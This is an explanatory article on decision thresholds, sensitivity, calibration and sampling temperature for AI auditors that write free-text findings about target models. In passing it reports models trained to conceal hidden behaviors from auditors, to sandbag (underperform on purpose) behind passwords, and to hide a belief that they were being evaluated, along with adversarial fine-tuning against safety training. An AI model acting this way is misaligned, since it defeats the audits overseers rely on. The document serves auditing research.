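# Decision thresholds and confidence calibration for AI auditors that write their own findings

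## How an AI auditor can be wrong, and how detection errors are measured

Developers audit language models before release for behavior that training produced by accident or that someone added on purpose. Other language models now do part of this work. A *generative auditor* is a language model, or an agent built on one, that examines another model (the *target model*) and writes what it found in ordinary sentences. Each claim it writes is a *finding*. A generative auditor can miss a behavior the target has or report one the target lacks. How often it makes either error depends partly on how well it can distinguish models that have a behavior from models that don't, and partly on how much evidence it requires before reporting a finding.

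Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviors, then trained the models not to confess it. A model with the behavior "Increasing Pep" gets drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in one version of the experiment, read summaries of 50 conversations that Petri, another auditing tool, had held with it. The summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy, meaning undue flattery of the user and agreement with them. It correctly suspected that the model had a hidden behavior but misidentified which one.

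### What the auditors look at

Some auditors read the target's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called *activation oracles*, to answer questions about these numbers. The researcher runs the target on a prompt and copies its activations. The oracle's prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question in plain English. The researcher adds the copied activations, scaled to a matching size, to the oracle's internal state at the placeholder positions. In one case, the target had learned to play the game Taboo, giving hints toward a secret word without ever saying it. When asked about the target's activations, the oracle named the secret word, "tree".

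*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that trains two models together. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match but does not directly reward true descriptions. The method is still useful, and in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated and did not say so. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes such tools as common in pre-deployment audits, but notes that their text often contains significant hallucinations. Demand for them is likely to grow anyway. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) worries that reading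 a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as more of the model's thinking goes unwritten.

An *introspection adapter* is a small set of extra weights that gets a target model to describe its own behavior. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, each with a known behavior, and then trained a single adapter for all of them. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new fine-tune of the same base model and ask the model whether it has any unusual characteristics.

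Another kind of auditor is an agent that investigates, like the one that misread Increasing Pep. It questions the target over many turns, chooses its own tools (which can include an activation oracle) and writes up its conclusions.

### Why a written finding carries no score

A spam filter gives each message a score, and its operator chooses the threshold for marking a message as spam. A generative auditor instead writes a sentence such as "The secret word is tree", which reads the same whether the evidence for it was overwhelming or close to nil. Karvonen and colleagues report this limitation in their oracles. Because the oracles were not trained to express uncertainty, they often answer even when their confidence is low.

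An AI auditor that writes its own findings still has a decision threshold, because something determines whether it reports a finding or says nothing. Nobody chose that threshold; it depends on the training data, the wording of the question and the settings for generating text. An oracle that has to name a secret word will name one even without evidence, so its threshold is effectively zero.

Researchers can attach a number to an auditor's written finding by asking the auditor how sure it is, looking up the probability it assigned to its own words, or asking the same question many times and counting the answers. They can also tell an agent to end its audit with a score. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) uses this last method. Its agent inspects models that customers have fine-tuned through a provider's interface. The agent looks at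 the training data, compares the model before and after fine-tuning, and gives a risk score from 0 to 10. Any score at or above a chosen threshold marks the fine-tune as adversarial. Researchers can apply the usual detection statistics to such scores.

### Four outcomes, at two levels

Counting errors takes targets whose true condition the researcher already knows. An *implanted behavior* is one that researchers trained into a target on purpose, so that they know the right finding. A *clean control* is a model or an input that they know to lack the behavior in question. For any one behavior there are then four possible outcomes:

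| | Target has the behavior | Target lacks the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor reports it | Hit | False accusation |
| Auditor does not report it | Miss | Correct silence |

The *hit rate* is the share of guilty cases that the auditor reports. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of innocent cases that it reports ("false alarm" is the older term for a false accusation). A benchmark made up only of guilty models can therefore measure the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate. Egler and colleagues note that in the earlier auditing games, the target was always misaligned and the players had to find out how. Their own agent has to decide whether anything is wrong, so they included five benign fine-tunes alongside eight attacks. They audited each of the 13 models 20 times with every set of tools.

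A model counted as clean can still have real flaws. Harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, and Egler and colleagues attribute part of their false-alarm rate to the agent noticing this. AuditBench has a similar problem. It leaves in the quirks that the base model already had, but its answer key lists only the implanted behavior, so an agent can report something true and get no credit.

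The table also doesn't specify whether a case is a single finding or a whole model, and the result of the Increasing Pep audit depends on which it is. If each finding is a case, the agent made two errors, because it missed the pep and alleged a sycophancy that the researchers had not implanted. If each model is a case, the agent only has to judge whether the target hides something, so any suspicion of this target counts as a hit. An auditor can therefore have a good record at one level and a bad record at the other.

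Shenoy and colleagues found the same split when they applied their adapter to two models that another team had trained to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. The adapter's reports correctly indicated that the models sandbagged, but got the details wrong. A typical report said that the model would answer questions about current events incorrectly unless the prompt contained a password. Both the topic and the password came from the adapter's own training examples. Such details are *confabulations*, specific statements that the auditor generates and that nothing in the target supports.

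An auditor's false-alarm rate can be much higher at the model level than at the finding level. Suppose an auditor checks a clean model for ten separate behaviors and has an independent 5% chance of a false accusation on each. The chance of no accusations is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the auditor would falsely accuse about 40% of clean models of at least one behavior.

Free-text findings also have to be compared with the truth, and most of this research uses another language model to do this according to written rules. Shenoy and colleagues' rules accept "I sandbag on math problems" for a model that sandbags on number theory, but reject "I sometimes communicate poorly" as too generic for one that writes overlong answers. Looser rules would raise the hit rate without any change in the auditor. Vagueness can also reduce the number of claims marked false, because a statement that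 commits to little is hard to disprove. When Bazzani and Mossing trained their autoencoders at length with a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

### Evidence, sensitivity and threshold

The mathematics for this comes from fields outside AI research. Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar and hearing, and David Green and John Swets gave it its standard form in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. Swets later applied it to diagnostic systems, including medical imaging, where people reading scans face the same trade-off between missed tumors and false alarms. The study of stated confidence draws separately on meteorology, where Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probabilistic weather forecasts in 1950.

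Signal detection theory assumes that an observer reduces everything they take in to a single number, the evidence. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, a study of airport screeners, explains the reasoning. The process that produces the evidence is noisy, so the number varies among bags with a forbidden item and among bags without one. The average is higher for bags with an item, but the two distributions overlap, so no cutoff separates the groups perfectly. The screener sets a *threshold*, also called the *criterion*, and reports an item whenever the evidence exceeds it. For an AI auditor, the evidence might be a risk score or the number of times out of ten that it gave the same answer.

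In the simplest version both spreads are bell curves of the same width. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between their centers, measured in standard deviations. Nobody has to see the curves to work it out, because the two error rates are enough:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. When d′ is 0, the guilty and innocent cases look identical. When d′ is 1, a threshold midway between the centers gives 69% hits and 31% false alarms. When d′ is 3, a midway threshold gives 93% hits and 7% false alarms.

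The position of the threshold has its own measure:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The criterion is zero at the midpoint, positive for a strict auditor and negative for a lenient one. The sign convention differs between papers. For instance, *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* omits the minus sign from the formula, so a strict auditor has a negative criterion.

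Suppose two auditors each examine 100 guilty models and 100 clean controls. Evidence scores average 0 for the clean models and 1.5 for the guilty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The lenient auditor reports any model that scores above 0.5, while the strict auditor reports only those above 1.5.

| | Lenient auditor | Strict auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 100 guilty) | 84 | 50 |
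| Misses | 16 | 50 |
| False accusations (of 100 clean) | 31 | 7 |
| Correct silences | 69 | 93 |
| d′ | 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5 | 0 − (−1.5) = 1.5 |
| c | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Share of accusations that are true | 73% | 88% |

The two auditors are equally good at telling models that have the behavior from models that don't, and either could match the other by moving its threshold. The lenient auditor has a much higher hit rate, and a much larger share of the strict auditor's accusations are correct, but these differences come from their thresholds. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* reports d′ because people with identical detection ability can have different hit and false-alarm rates if they differ in how readily they say yes. Which auditor is preferable depends on how harmful each kind of error is and on the *base rate*, the share of audited models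 that have the behavior.

In a small audit, the hit rate can be 100% or the false-alarm rate 0%, and either gives an infinite z. The usual correction adds half a case to each count and one case to each total, so zero false accusations in 20 clean controls becomes 0.5 in 21, or 2.4%.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

Each threshold produces one pair of hit rate and false-alarm rate, called the *operating point*. The *ROC curve* (short for receiver operating characteristic) plots these points for every threshold, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the auditor reports nothing and both rates are zero, to the top right corner, where it flags every case and both rates are 100%. A good auditor's curve bows toward the top left, while the curve of an auditor whose evidence is worthless follows the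 diagonal between those two corners.

The area under the curve, *AUROC*, summarizes the whole curve in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen guilty case shows more evidence than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The two auditors in the example are on the same curve, which has an AUROC of 0.86.

AUROC doesn't require scores to follow bell curves, but it averages over every threshold, including those that nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all innocent customers. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently at a usable threshold. Egler and colleagues' agent had an AUROC of 0.811 with most of its tools switched on, and the same AUROC when it could also run Python code. But at a threshold that falsely flags 1% of benign audits, its detection rate was 4.2% without Python and 56.2% with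 it. A simpler set of tools had the highest AUROC, 0.865, and a detection rate of 47.7% at that threshold.

Those figures are fragile. There were 100 benign audits per set of tools, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means a single audit. If the agent gives one harmless model a very high score, the threshold has to rise above that score and the detection rate falls sharply. With Python, allowing no false alarms cut detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the two setups had nearly equal detection rates, 59.5% and 60.1%. Low false-alarm rates matter most to a provider with many honest customers, but they are also where a small set of benign audits gives the least reliable estimates.

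### When guilty cases vary more than innocent ones

The formula for d′ assumes that both bell curves are equally wide. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* notes that this is often false in detection tasks, because the evidence tends to vary more when a target is present. The same is probably true of audits, since some hidden behaviors are blatant and others subtle. In AuditBench, the agent with only basic chat tools identified the animal-welfare behavior in 60 of 64 runs, but the habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

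The value of d′ depends on the threshold when the guilty curve is wider than the clean one. If the clean curve still has a center of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the guilty curve still has a center of 1.5 but now has a standard deviation of 1.5, the formula gives a d′ of 1.17 at a threshold of 0.5, 1.50 at 1.5, and 1.83 at 2.5. The auditor seems to become more perceptive as it becomes stricter, even though the evidence hasn't changed. Comparing a lenient auditor with a strict one on d′ alone can therefore be misleading.

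To check for the problem, plot z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) for several thresholds. With bell-shaped evidence the points fall on a straight line, and its slope, s, is the innocent standard deviation divided by the guilty one. A slope of 1 means equal widths. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, treated three small language models as observers whose task was to tell their own correct answers from their incorrect ones, and found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions. For human memory of studied words a typical value is about 0.8. A corrected measure of sensitivity uses the slope:

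d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

In the example, s is 0.67 and d_a is 1.18 at all three thresholds, as it should be. (Cacioli prints the formula with s on the hit-rate term, which is correct only if s stands for the inverse ratio.) Estimating the slope requires at least two operating points, and an auditor that only writes sentences supplies one, which is another reason to want a score.

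### Calibration is a separate matter

So far, the evidence only has to rank cases correctly. A reader who sees "90% confident" in an audit report also expects about nine in ten such findings to be true. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of findings that prove correct.

The common measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Sort the findings into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

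ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of findings in group b and N the total. Say an auditor makes 50 findings at 90% confidence, of which 30 are true, and 50 at 60% confidence, of which 25 are true. The gaps are 0.30 and 0.10, and the ECE is 0.20.

An auditor can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't distinguish true findings from false ones. Suppose 40 out of 100 findings are true, and the auditor assigns 40% confidence to every finding. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because true and false findings get the same score. Any threshold would accept either all of the findings or none of them.

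An auditor can also be badly calibrated but separate true findings from false ones perfectly. Suppose another auditor gives 99% to each of the 40 true findings and 98% to each of the 60 false ones. Its ECE is close to 0.6, and anyone who took the percentages at face value would believe all 60 false findings. Yet its AUROC is 1, and a cut at 98.5% makes no errors. Given some findings with known answers, a researcher could relabel 99% as "true" and 98% as "false" and repair the calibration completely. Relabelling can't help the auditor that always states 40%, because it gives true and false findings the same score. Cacioli concludes that a model needs recalibration if it discriminates well but states its confidence badly, and better training if it cannot discriminate.

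The *Brier score* takes each finding's stated probability, subtracts 1 if the finding is true and 0 if it is false, squares the result, and averages over all findings. Lower is better. It responds to ranking as well as to calibration, and for that reason many people prefer it to ECE, but a single total can still mislead. The auditor that always says 40% scores 0.24. The one that ranks perfectly scores 0.58, so the Brier score favors the auditor with no ability to discriminate. Splitting the score into its standard components brings the difference out:

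Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration gap. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between the groups. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of true findings, so it is 0.24 for both auditors. The constant auditor's reliability and resolution terms are both 0. The other auditor has a reliability term of 0.58, because of its severe overconfidence, and a resolution of 0.24, the highest possible value here. After relabeling, its Brier score would drop to zero.

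### Temperature, greedy decoding and repeated sampling

A language model does not produce a sentence directly. At each step it computes a number, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(ℓ_i / T) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j / T)

Here ℓ_i is the logit of token i, and T is the *temperature*, which the user sets. Suppose an activation oracle is about to name a secret word, and the candidates "tree", "leaf" and "moon" have logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 they are 87%, 12% and 2%, and at 2 they are 51%, 31% and 19%. A higher temperature makes the oracle choose a less likely word more often, but it doesn't change how the words rank.

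*Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step instead of sampling, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature toward zero. In principle, it gives the same answer every time. Another approach is to sample several answers at a temperature above zero and compare them. The *agreement rate* is the share of samples that give the same answer, and it can serve as a rough measure of confidence. For "tree", it is about 67% at a temperature of 1. Ten greedy runs would all agree whatever the logits were, so the agreement rate is informative only when the temperature is high enough for answers to differ. Its meaning also depends on the temperature, since the same logits would give a rate of about 87% at 0.5.

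An auditor's *decoding settings* are its temperature, the number of samples and the rule for combining them. The combining rule acts as a detection threshold. Suppose an auditor draws ten samples from each target, and mentions a certain behavior in 30% of samples when the target has it and 10% when the target is clean. If one mention is enough for a finding, the auditor catches 97% of the targets that have the behavior but also flags 65% of the clean ones. If a finding requires at least three mentions, those figures fall to 62% and 7%. With at least five, they fall to 15% and 0.2%. Cacioli found that changing the temperature changed the measured sensitivity as well as the threshold.

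This arithmetic assumes that the auditor makes false mentions at the same 10% rate for every clean target, but the rate may vary between real targets. If something about one harmless model leads the auditor to the same confabulation in eight samples out of ten, more samples will only make the false finding look more certain. Repetition averages out the randomness of decoding but doesn't correct a consistent mistake, so an agreement rate needs checking against clean controls before anyone treats it as the probability that a finding is true.

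## Does temperature work as a detection threshold? A test on factual questions

If temperature controlled how cautious a model is, as people often assume, an operator could set an auditor's threshold by lowering the temperature to avoid false accusations and raising it to avoid misses. For yes-or-no questions, a short calculation shows when this works. Free-text findings require an experiment, and Cacioli ran one in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*.

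### Yes-or-no questions with many samples

Suppose an auditor must answer "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a target has some behavior. Let the *margin*, m, be the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Ignoring all other tokens, the softmax formula reduces to

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m / T))

The operator draws many samples and flags the target when the share of "Yes" answers reaches some cutoff τ. With enough samples that share is P(yes), and solving P(yes) ≥ τ for the margin gives

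m ≥ T × ln(τ / (1 − τ))

The right-hand side is an ordinary detection threshold. Temperature and cutoff appear only there, so changing either one moves the operating point along the same ROC curve without changing the auditor's sensitivity.

As an example, take margins that average −1 for clean targets and +1 for guilty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so that d′ is 2. The operator flags a target when at least 75% of the answers are "Yes":

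| Temperature | Threshold on the margin | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 67% | 6.1% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 2.20 | 12% | 0.07% |

Here a higher temperature makes the auditor stricter, contrary to the popular picture, because it pulls every share toward one half and fewer targets reach 75%. With a cutoff below one half, the logarithm is negative, so a higher temperature makes the auditor more lenient. Temperature and cutoff are also interchangeable. For example, a 90% cutoff at a temperature of 0.5 is the same rule as a 75% cutoff at a temperature of 1, because ln 9 is twice ln 3.

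At a cutoff of one half, the logarithm is zero, so temperature has no effect. A majority vote at any temperature flags the targets whose margin is positive, and so does greedy decoding.

This is a problem if the auditor tends to prefer one of the two words, as some activation oracles do with "No". In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured such preferences with questions like whether a humidifier is a wise choice for a very dry room. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could estimate well, 18 answered "Yes" less often than the facts warranted. They then reversed the wording ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that "No" meant using the tool. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent caution was almost entirely a preference for the word "No". The other 12 were cautious under both wordings.

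A preference like this subtracts a constant from every margin. Changing the temperature can't undo that in a majority vote, but adding a constant back to the "Yes" logit can. Dong, Hu and colleagues also tried this, choosing the constant from fifty labeled examples per benchmark. The adjustment did as well as a more elaborate method, which altered the model's activations, in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. An operator with access to the logits can therefore set the threshold more directly by adding a constant than by changing the temperature.

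### A single sample is a random threshold

Many audits ask a question only once. The answer is then random, with probability P(yes) of being "yes", so two targets with the same margin can get different verdicts. This is mathematically equivalent to comparing the margin with a new random threshold each time, drawn from a logistic distribution with mean zero and variance π²T²/3.

That noise adds to the existing spread of the margins. At a temperature of 1 its variance is 3.29, so the total standard deviation in the example grows from 1 to √4.29, or 2.07. The guilty and clean groups are still 2 units apart, but that is now only 0.97 standard deviations. The auditor's sensitivity falls by about half, even though its underlying ability to detect problems has not changed. (The d′ formula gives a slightly higher figure of 1.03, from hit and false-alarm rates of about 70% and 30%, because a logistic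 curve is not quite a bell curve.) At a temperature of 0.5 the distance is 1.48 standard deviations, and at 2 it is 0.53.

Researchers have described the same effect in animals and people. *Signal detection in animal psychoacoustics*, which includes hearing tests on ferrets, reports that unsystematic variation in the criterion lowers d′, and that signal detection theory can't distinguish this variation from poor hearing. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* likewise finds that standard methods underestimate sensitivity when the criterion fluctuates. The remedy is easier with an AI auditor, because the operator can lower the temperature or ask again.

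### The number of samples is a setting too

Asking again raises the question of how many answers should count as a finding. Suppose a guilty model yields a certain finding in 25% of samples and an innocent one in 5%. If samples are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of at least r mentions in k samples:

P(at least r of k) = Σ_{j=r}^{k} C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k−j)

Here p is the chance of a mention in one sample, and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k samples contain it.

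| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 25% | 5% |
| Any of 10 | 94% | 40% |
| At least 2 of 10 | 76% | 8.6% |
| At least 3 of 10 | 47% | 1.2% |
| Any of 30 | over 99.9% | 79% |
| At least 5 of 30 | 90% | 1.6% |

At 10 samples, changing the required count only moves the threshold, as before, but going from 10 samples to 30 increases sensitivity. "At least 5 of 30" has nearly twice the hit rate of "at least 3 of 10" at about the same false-alarm rate. "Any of 30" makes poor use of the extra samples, because each one is another chance to flag an innocent model. An operator who raises the number of samples has to raise the required count as well.

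"Any of 10" amounts to a cutoff of 10%, well below one half, so under this rule temperature does work as a detection threshold, as is popularly believed. If the finding is a "Yes" to a yes-or-no question, halving the temperature to 0.5 cuts the per-sample rates from 25% and 5% to 10% and 0.3%. "Any of 10" then gives 65% hits and 2.7% false alarms. Doubling the temperature to 2 gives 99% hits and 87% false alarms. Temperature's reputation as a threshold may come from people who sample a few times and look for anything alarming, because they are using a very low cutoff.

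The table again assumes that all innocent models share one rate, which rarely holds in practice. Liu (2026) explains in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that repeated calls are independent only given the item's success rate. Across items they are correlated, because calls on the same item share whatever makes it easy or hard. Suppose that one innocent model in ten draws the false finding in half of all samples and the other nine never do. The average is still 5%. "Any of 10" now flags 10% of innocent models instead of 40%, but "at least 3 of 10" flags 9.5% instead of 1.2%, so the stricter rule barely reduces false accusations.

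Liu's method for majority votes also suggests checking this by drawing only two samples for every clean control and counting how often both contain the false finding. If all controls share a 5% rate, this happens in 0.25% of them (0.05 squared), compared with 2.5% in the uneven case. With 400 controls, the expected counts are one and ten.

Measured detection rates fall well short of what the binomial formula predicts. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, studied an auditor that reads code written by another model and decides whether to block it. Tests hidden from the auditor determined whether the code was defective. On a single reading, the auditor blocked 10.7% of 110 defective programs. Over eight readings, it blocked 30.0% of them at least once, along with 16.0% of 150 correct programs. Eight independent readings at 10.7% each would have caught about 60% of the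 defective programs. The auditor evidently catches some defects on most readings and others on almost none. Pooling twenty readings from three families of auditor raised the hit rate to 48.2% and the false-alarm rate to 36.0%.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) looks more encouraging. One run of its detector found 36% to 41% of 59 confirmed hallucinations, and three runs together found 71% to 80%, almost exactly what we would expect if the runs were independent. More than half of the detected cases turned up in only one of the three runs. However, the check that confirmed the hallucinations covered only questions that some version of the detector had flagged, so the 59 exclude any hallucination that every version missed. The true hit rates are therefore probably lower, and the runs may be less independent than they look.

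Repetition also depends on some randomness in the auditor's output. Dong requested a temperature of 0 for one auditor, and its verdict varied between readings on only 3 of the 110 defective programs. The eighth reading added 0.23 percentage points to its hit rate, compared with 1.93 for the auditor that ran at its provider's default settings. The two auditors were also different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of temperature. Some operators can't choose the temperature at all. *BAIT* (2026), which tests whether six frontier models can find passages in news articles that bias readers, requested a temperature of 0 throughout but had to use the default where a provider's interface rejected that setting. Even at 0, repeated queries did not return identical outputs.

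### Cacioli's test

In psychology experiments, researchers can shift a person's criterion with money. Paying more for hits makes the person say yes more readily, and fining false alarms makes them more careful. Sensitivity should stay the same, because the person sees or hears the same things as before. Cacioli asked whether temperature also shifts a language model's criterion without changing its sensitivity, and preregistered the hypotheses.

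The test used three small models: the chat-tuned ("Instruct") and untuned ("Base") versions of Llama-3-8B, and the chat-tuned Mistral-7B. Each answered 5,000 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA and 3,000 from a second collection, Natural Questions, at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials. A program compared each answer with a list of accepted ones. The evidence was the average log-probability per token of the model's own answer, a measure of the probability the model assigned to the words it had just written. Correct answers stood in for guilty cases and incorrect answers for innocent ones.

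If temperature only moved the criterion, all seven temperatures would share one ROC curve. They did not. These are the results on TriviaQA at the lowest and highest temperatures:

| Model | AUROC | d_a | Criterion c | z-ROC slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.738 → 0.809 | 1.43 → 1.50 | −2.85 → −2.07 | 0.52 → 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.620 → 0.764 | 1.86 → 2.15 | −2.88 → −2.56 | 0.56 → 0.57 |
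| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.751 → 0.857 | 1.03 → 1.57 | −2.51 → −1.43 | 0.77 → 0.79 |

AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.14, and the criterion also moved. The same pattern appeared on Natural Questions. The rise in d_a, which allows for unequal spreads, is less certain. It is clear for the base model, but for the other two the confidence intervals at the two temperatures overlap. For the two Llama models, the z-ROC slope also rose with temperature on TriviaQA, so temperature changed the shape of the evidence distributions as well as their position.

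Meanwhile, the answers got worse, with one model's accuracy falling from 59.2% at the lowest temperature to 33.6% at the highest. Cacioli therefore attributes the higher AUROC to a wider gap between the probabilities of right and wrong answers, not to better knowledge.

The criterion was also most lenient at the lowest temperature, although the analogy with human observers implied that a low temperature would be the conservative setting. A negative c means a lenient observer, and c was most negative at the lowest temperature for all three models. This is probably because a model at a low temperature nearly always writes its most probable words, which gives both right and wrong answers high average probabilities, so more of both pass a fixed cutoff. An operator who lowered the temperature to make such a system more careful would see more wrong answers above the cutoff.

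### Why free text breaks the analogy

When the auditor answers yes or no, the margin between the two answers exists before sampling. Temperature changes how the auditor converts that margin into an answer, but not whether the target is guilty. When the auditor writes free text, the detector judges the answer itself, and temperature affects its content. Changing the temperature therefore replaces some of the cases the detector has to sort.

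A small example shows how a higher temperature can raise AUROC while lowering accuracy. A model answers 100 questions at a very low temperature. It gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and assigns every answer a probability of 80%. Identical probabilities can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. At a higher temperature, random sampling replaces 20 of the right answers with unlikely wrong ones, each with a probability of 10%. For simplicity, the original 40 errors don't change. Accuracy falls to 40%. Each right answer has a higher probability than the 20 new errors and the same probability as the 40 old ones, so the AUROC rises to 20/60 + ½ × 40/60 = 0.67. The increase comes entirely from the new low-probability errors, and the probabilities still don't distinguish the original 40 errors from right answers.

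Other experiments fit this account. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) trained detectors on a model's internal attention patterns, using equal numbers of hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers at every temperature. All the detectors did better at higher temperatures. The paper suggests that hallucinations at high temperatures may differ in kind from those at low ones. The errors that matter most for an auditor are those that persist at low temperature, such as a confabulation that the auditor rates as more probable than any alternative. A confidence measure can do well in a high-temperature test that includes few of these errors.

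When the confidence measure is built from repeated samples, the best temperature seems to depend on the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) measured how much the meaning of ten samples varied when models chose which software function to call. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced AUROC by up to 0.09. Raising it to 1.5 instead added up to 0.04, but temperatures above 1.5 undid the gain. Drawing 30 samples instead of 10 added 0.01 to 0.03. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), temperatures between 0.3 and 1.2 gave no consistent improvement. Higher temperatures produced more varied answers, but some of the variation was unrelated to whether the model was hallucinating.

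An operator can keep the two jobs of temperature apart. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) points out that the samples used to assess uncertainty can have a different temperature from the final answer. An auditor could write its finding once at a low temperature, and the operator could then sample at a temperature near 1 to see how often the same finding returns. The finding stays fixed while the operator varies the sampling and the required count, which restores the condition that made the yes-or-no calculation work. The agreement rate would still need calibrating, and researchers can tune the temperature for that too.

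### Wording as a threshold

Cacioli also tried a method closer to the payments in human experiments, using a system prompt to tell the models to be liberal or conservative about answering. The prompts did not produce graded shifts in the criterion. Under the conservative prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct declined 10.6% of questions and Mistral declined 8.0%. The criterion moved toward leniency by at most 0.11, while d_a fell by 0.11 to 0.25. Cacioli suspects that the prompt disrupted the models' processing.

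In another study, prompts were much better at shifting the decision threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, and counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit. The average criterion was 0.30 with a prompt that stressed refusal and 0.55 with one that stressed answering, and it was lower with the refusal prompt in all 13 models. Sensitivity varied less, ranging from 2.25 to 2.46 across the eight kinds of prompt. More explicit instructions made the models more likely to refuse but did not reliably make them better at distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones.

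In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) told GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium that one of two possible answers carried a high risk if wrong. In one task, the models had to say whether a sentence was missing a "the". GPT-5's criterion moved from below −0.6 to above +0.6 depending on which answer was the risky one, and the other two models' criteria mostly moved in the right direction too. A few prompts also changed d′, in one case by 41%.

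Model size can't be the whole reason for the disagreement, because Gupta and Tanwisuth's 13 models included Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to the models Cacioli tested. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. A prompt can bias a model's decision to refuse a request or its choice between two labels, but a model answering a trivia question makes no such decision unless it declines to answer. The criterion in Cacioli's analysis is a position on the model's probability scale, and there is no obvious reason why an instruction to be careful would move it.

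An auditor's decision about whether to report something is closer to the tasks where prompts worked. In Dong's study of code auditing, a sentence added to the auditor's rulebook told it to find what the visible tests do not cover. This raised the hit rate by 30.9 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 20.7. Wording can therefore set an auditor's threshold, but only coarsely. Nobody can calculate in advance how far a sentence will move the operating point, so the operator has to measure both error rates again after every edit.

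### How far the numbers can be trusted

The automatic scorer in Cacioli's experiment rejected 30.1% of correct answers, and it penalized some models more than others, although the original paper had assumed that it affected them all equally and left comparisons intact. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), which used the same trials and added a fourth model, compared the scorer with 1,200 human judgments and found that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. The scorer failed when a correct answer was inside a longer sentence, and some models were wordier than others. Fixing this raised Mistral's measured accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and overturned an earlier conclusion that the least accurate models had the most informative confidence. The repaired scorer still rejects some correct answers, which make up 18.4% of its rejections.

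Mistakes like these can distort the AUROC as well as add noise. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes how a confidence measure gets credit for predicting the scorer's mistakes when both depend on the length of the answer. Free-text audit findings are open to the same problem, because they vary in length and someone has to match them to an answer key.

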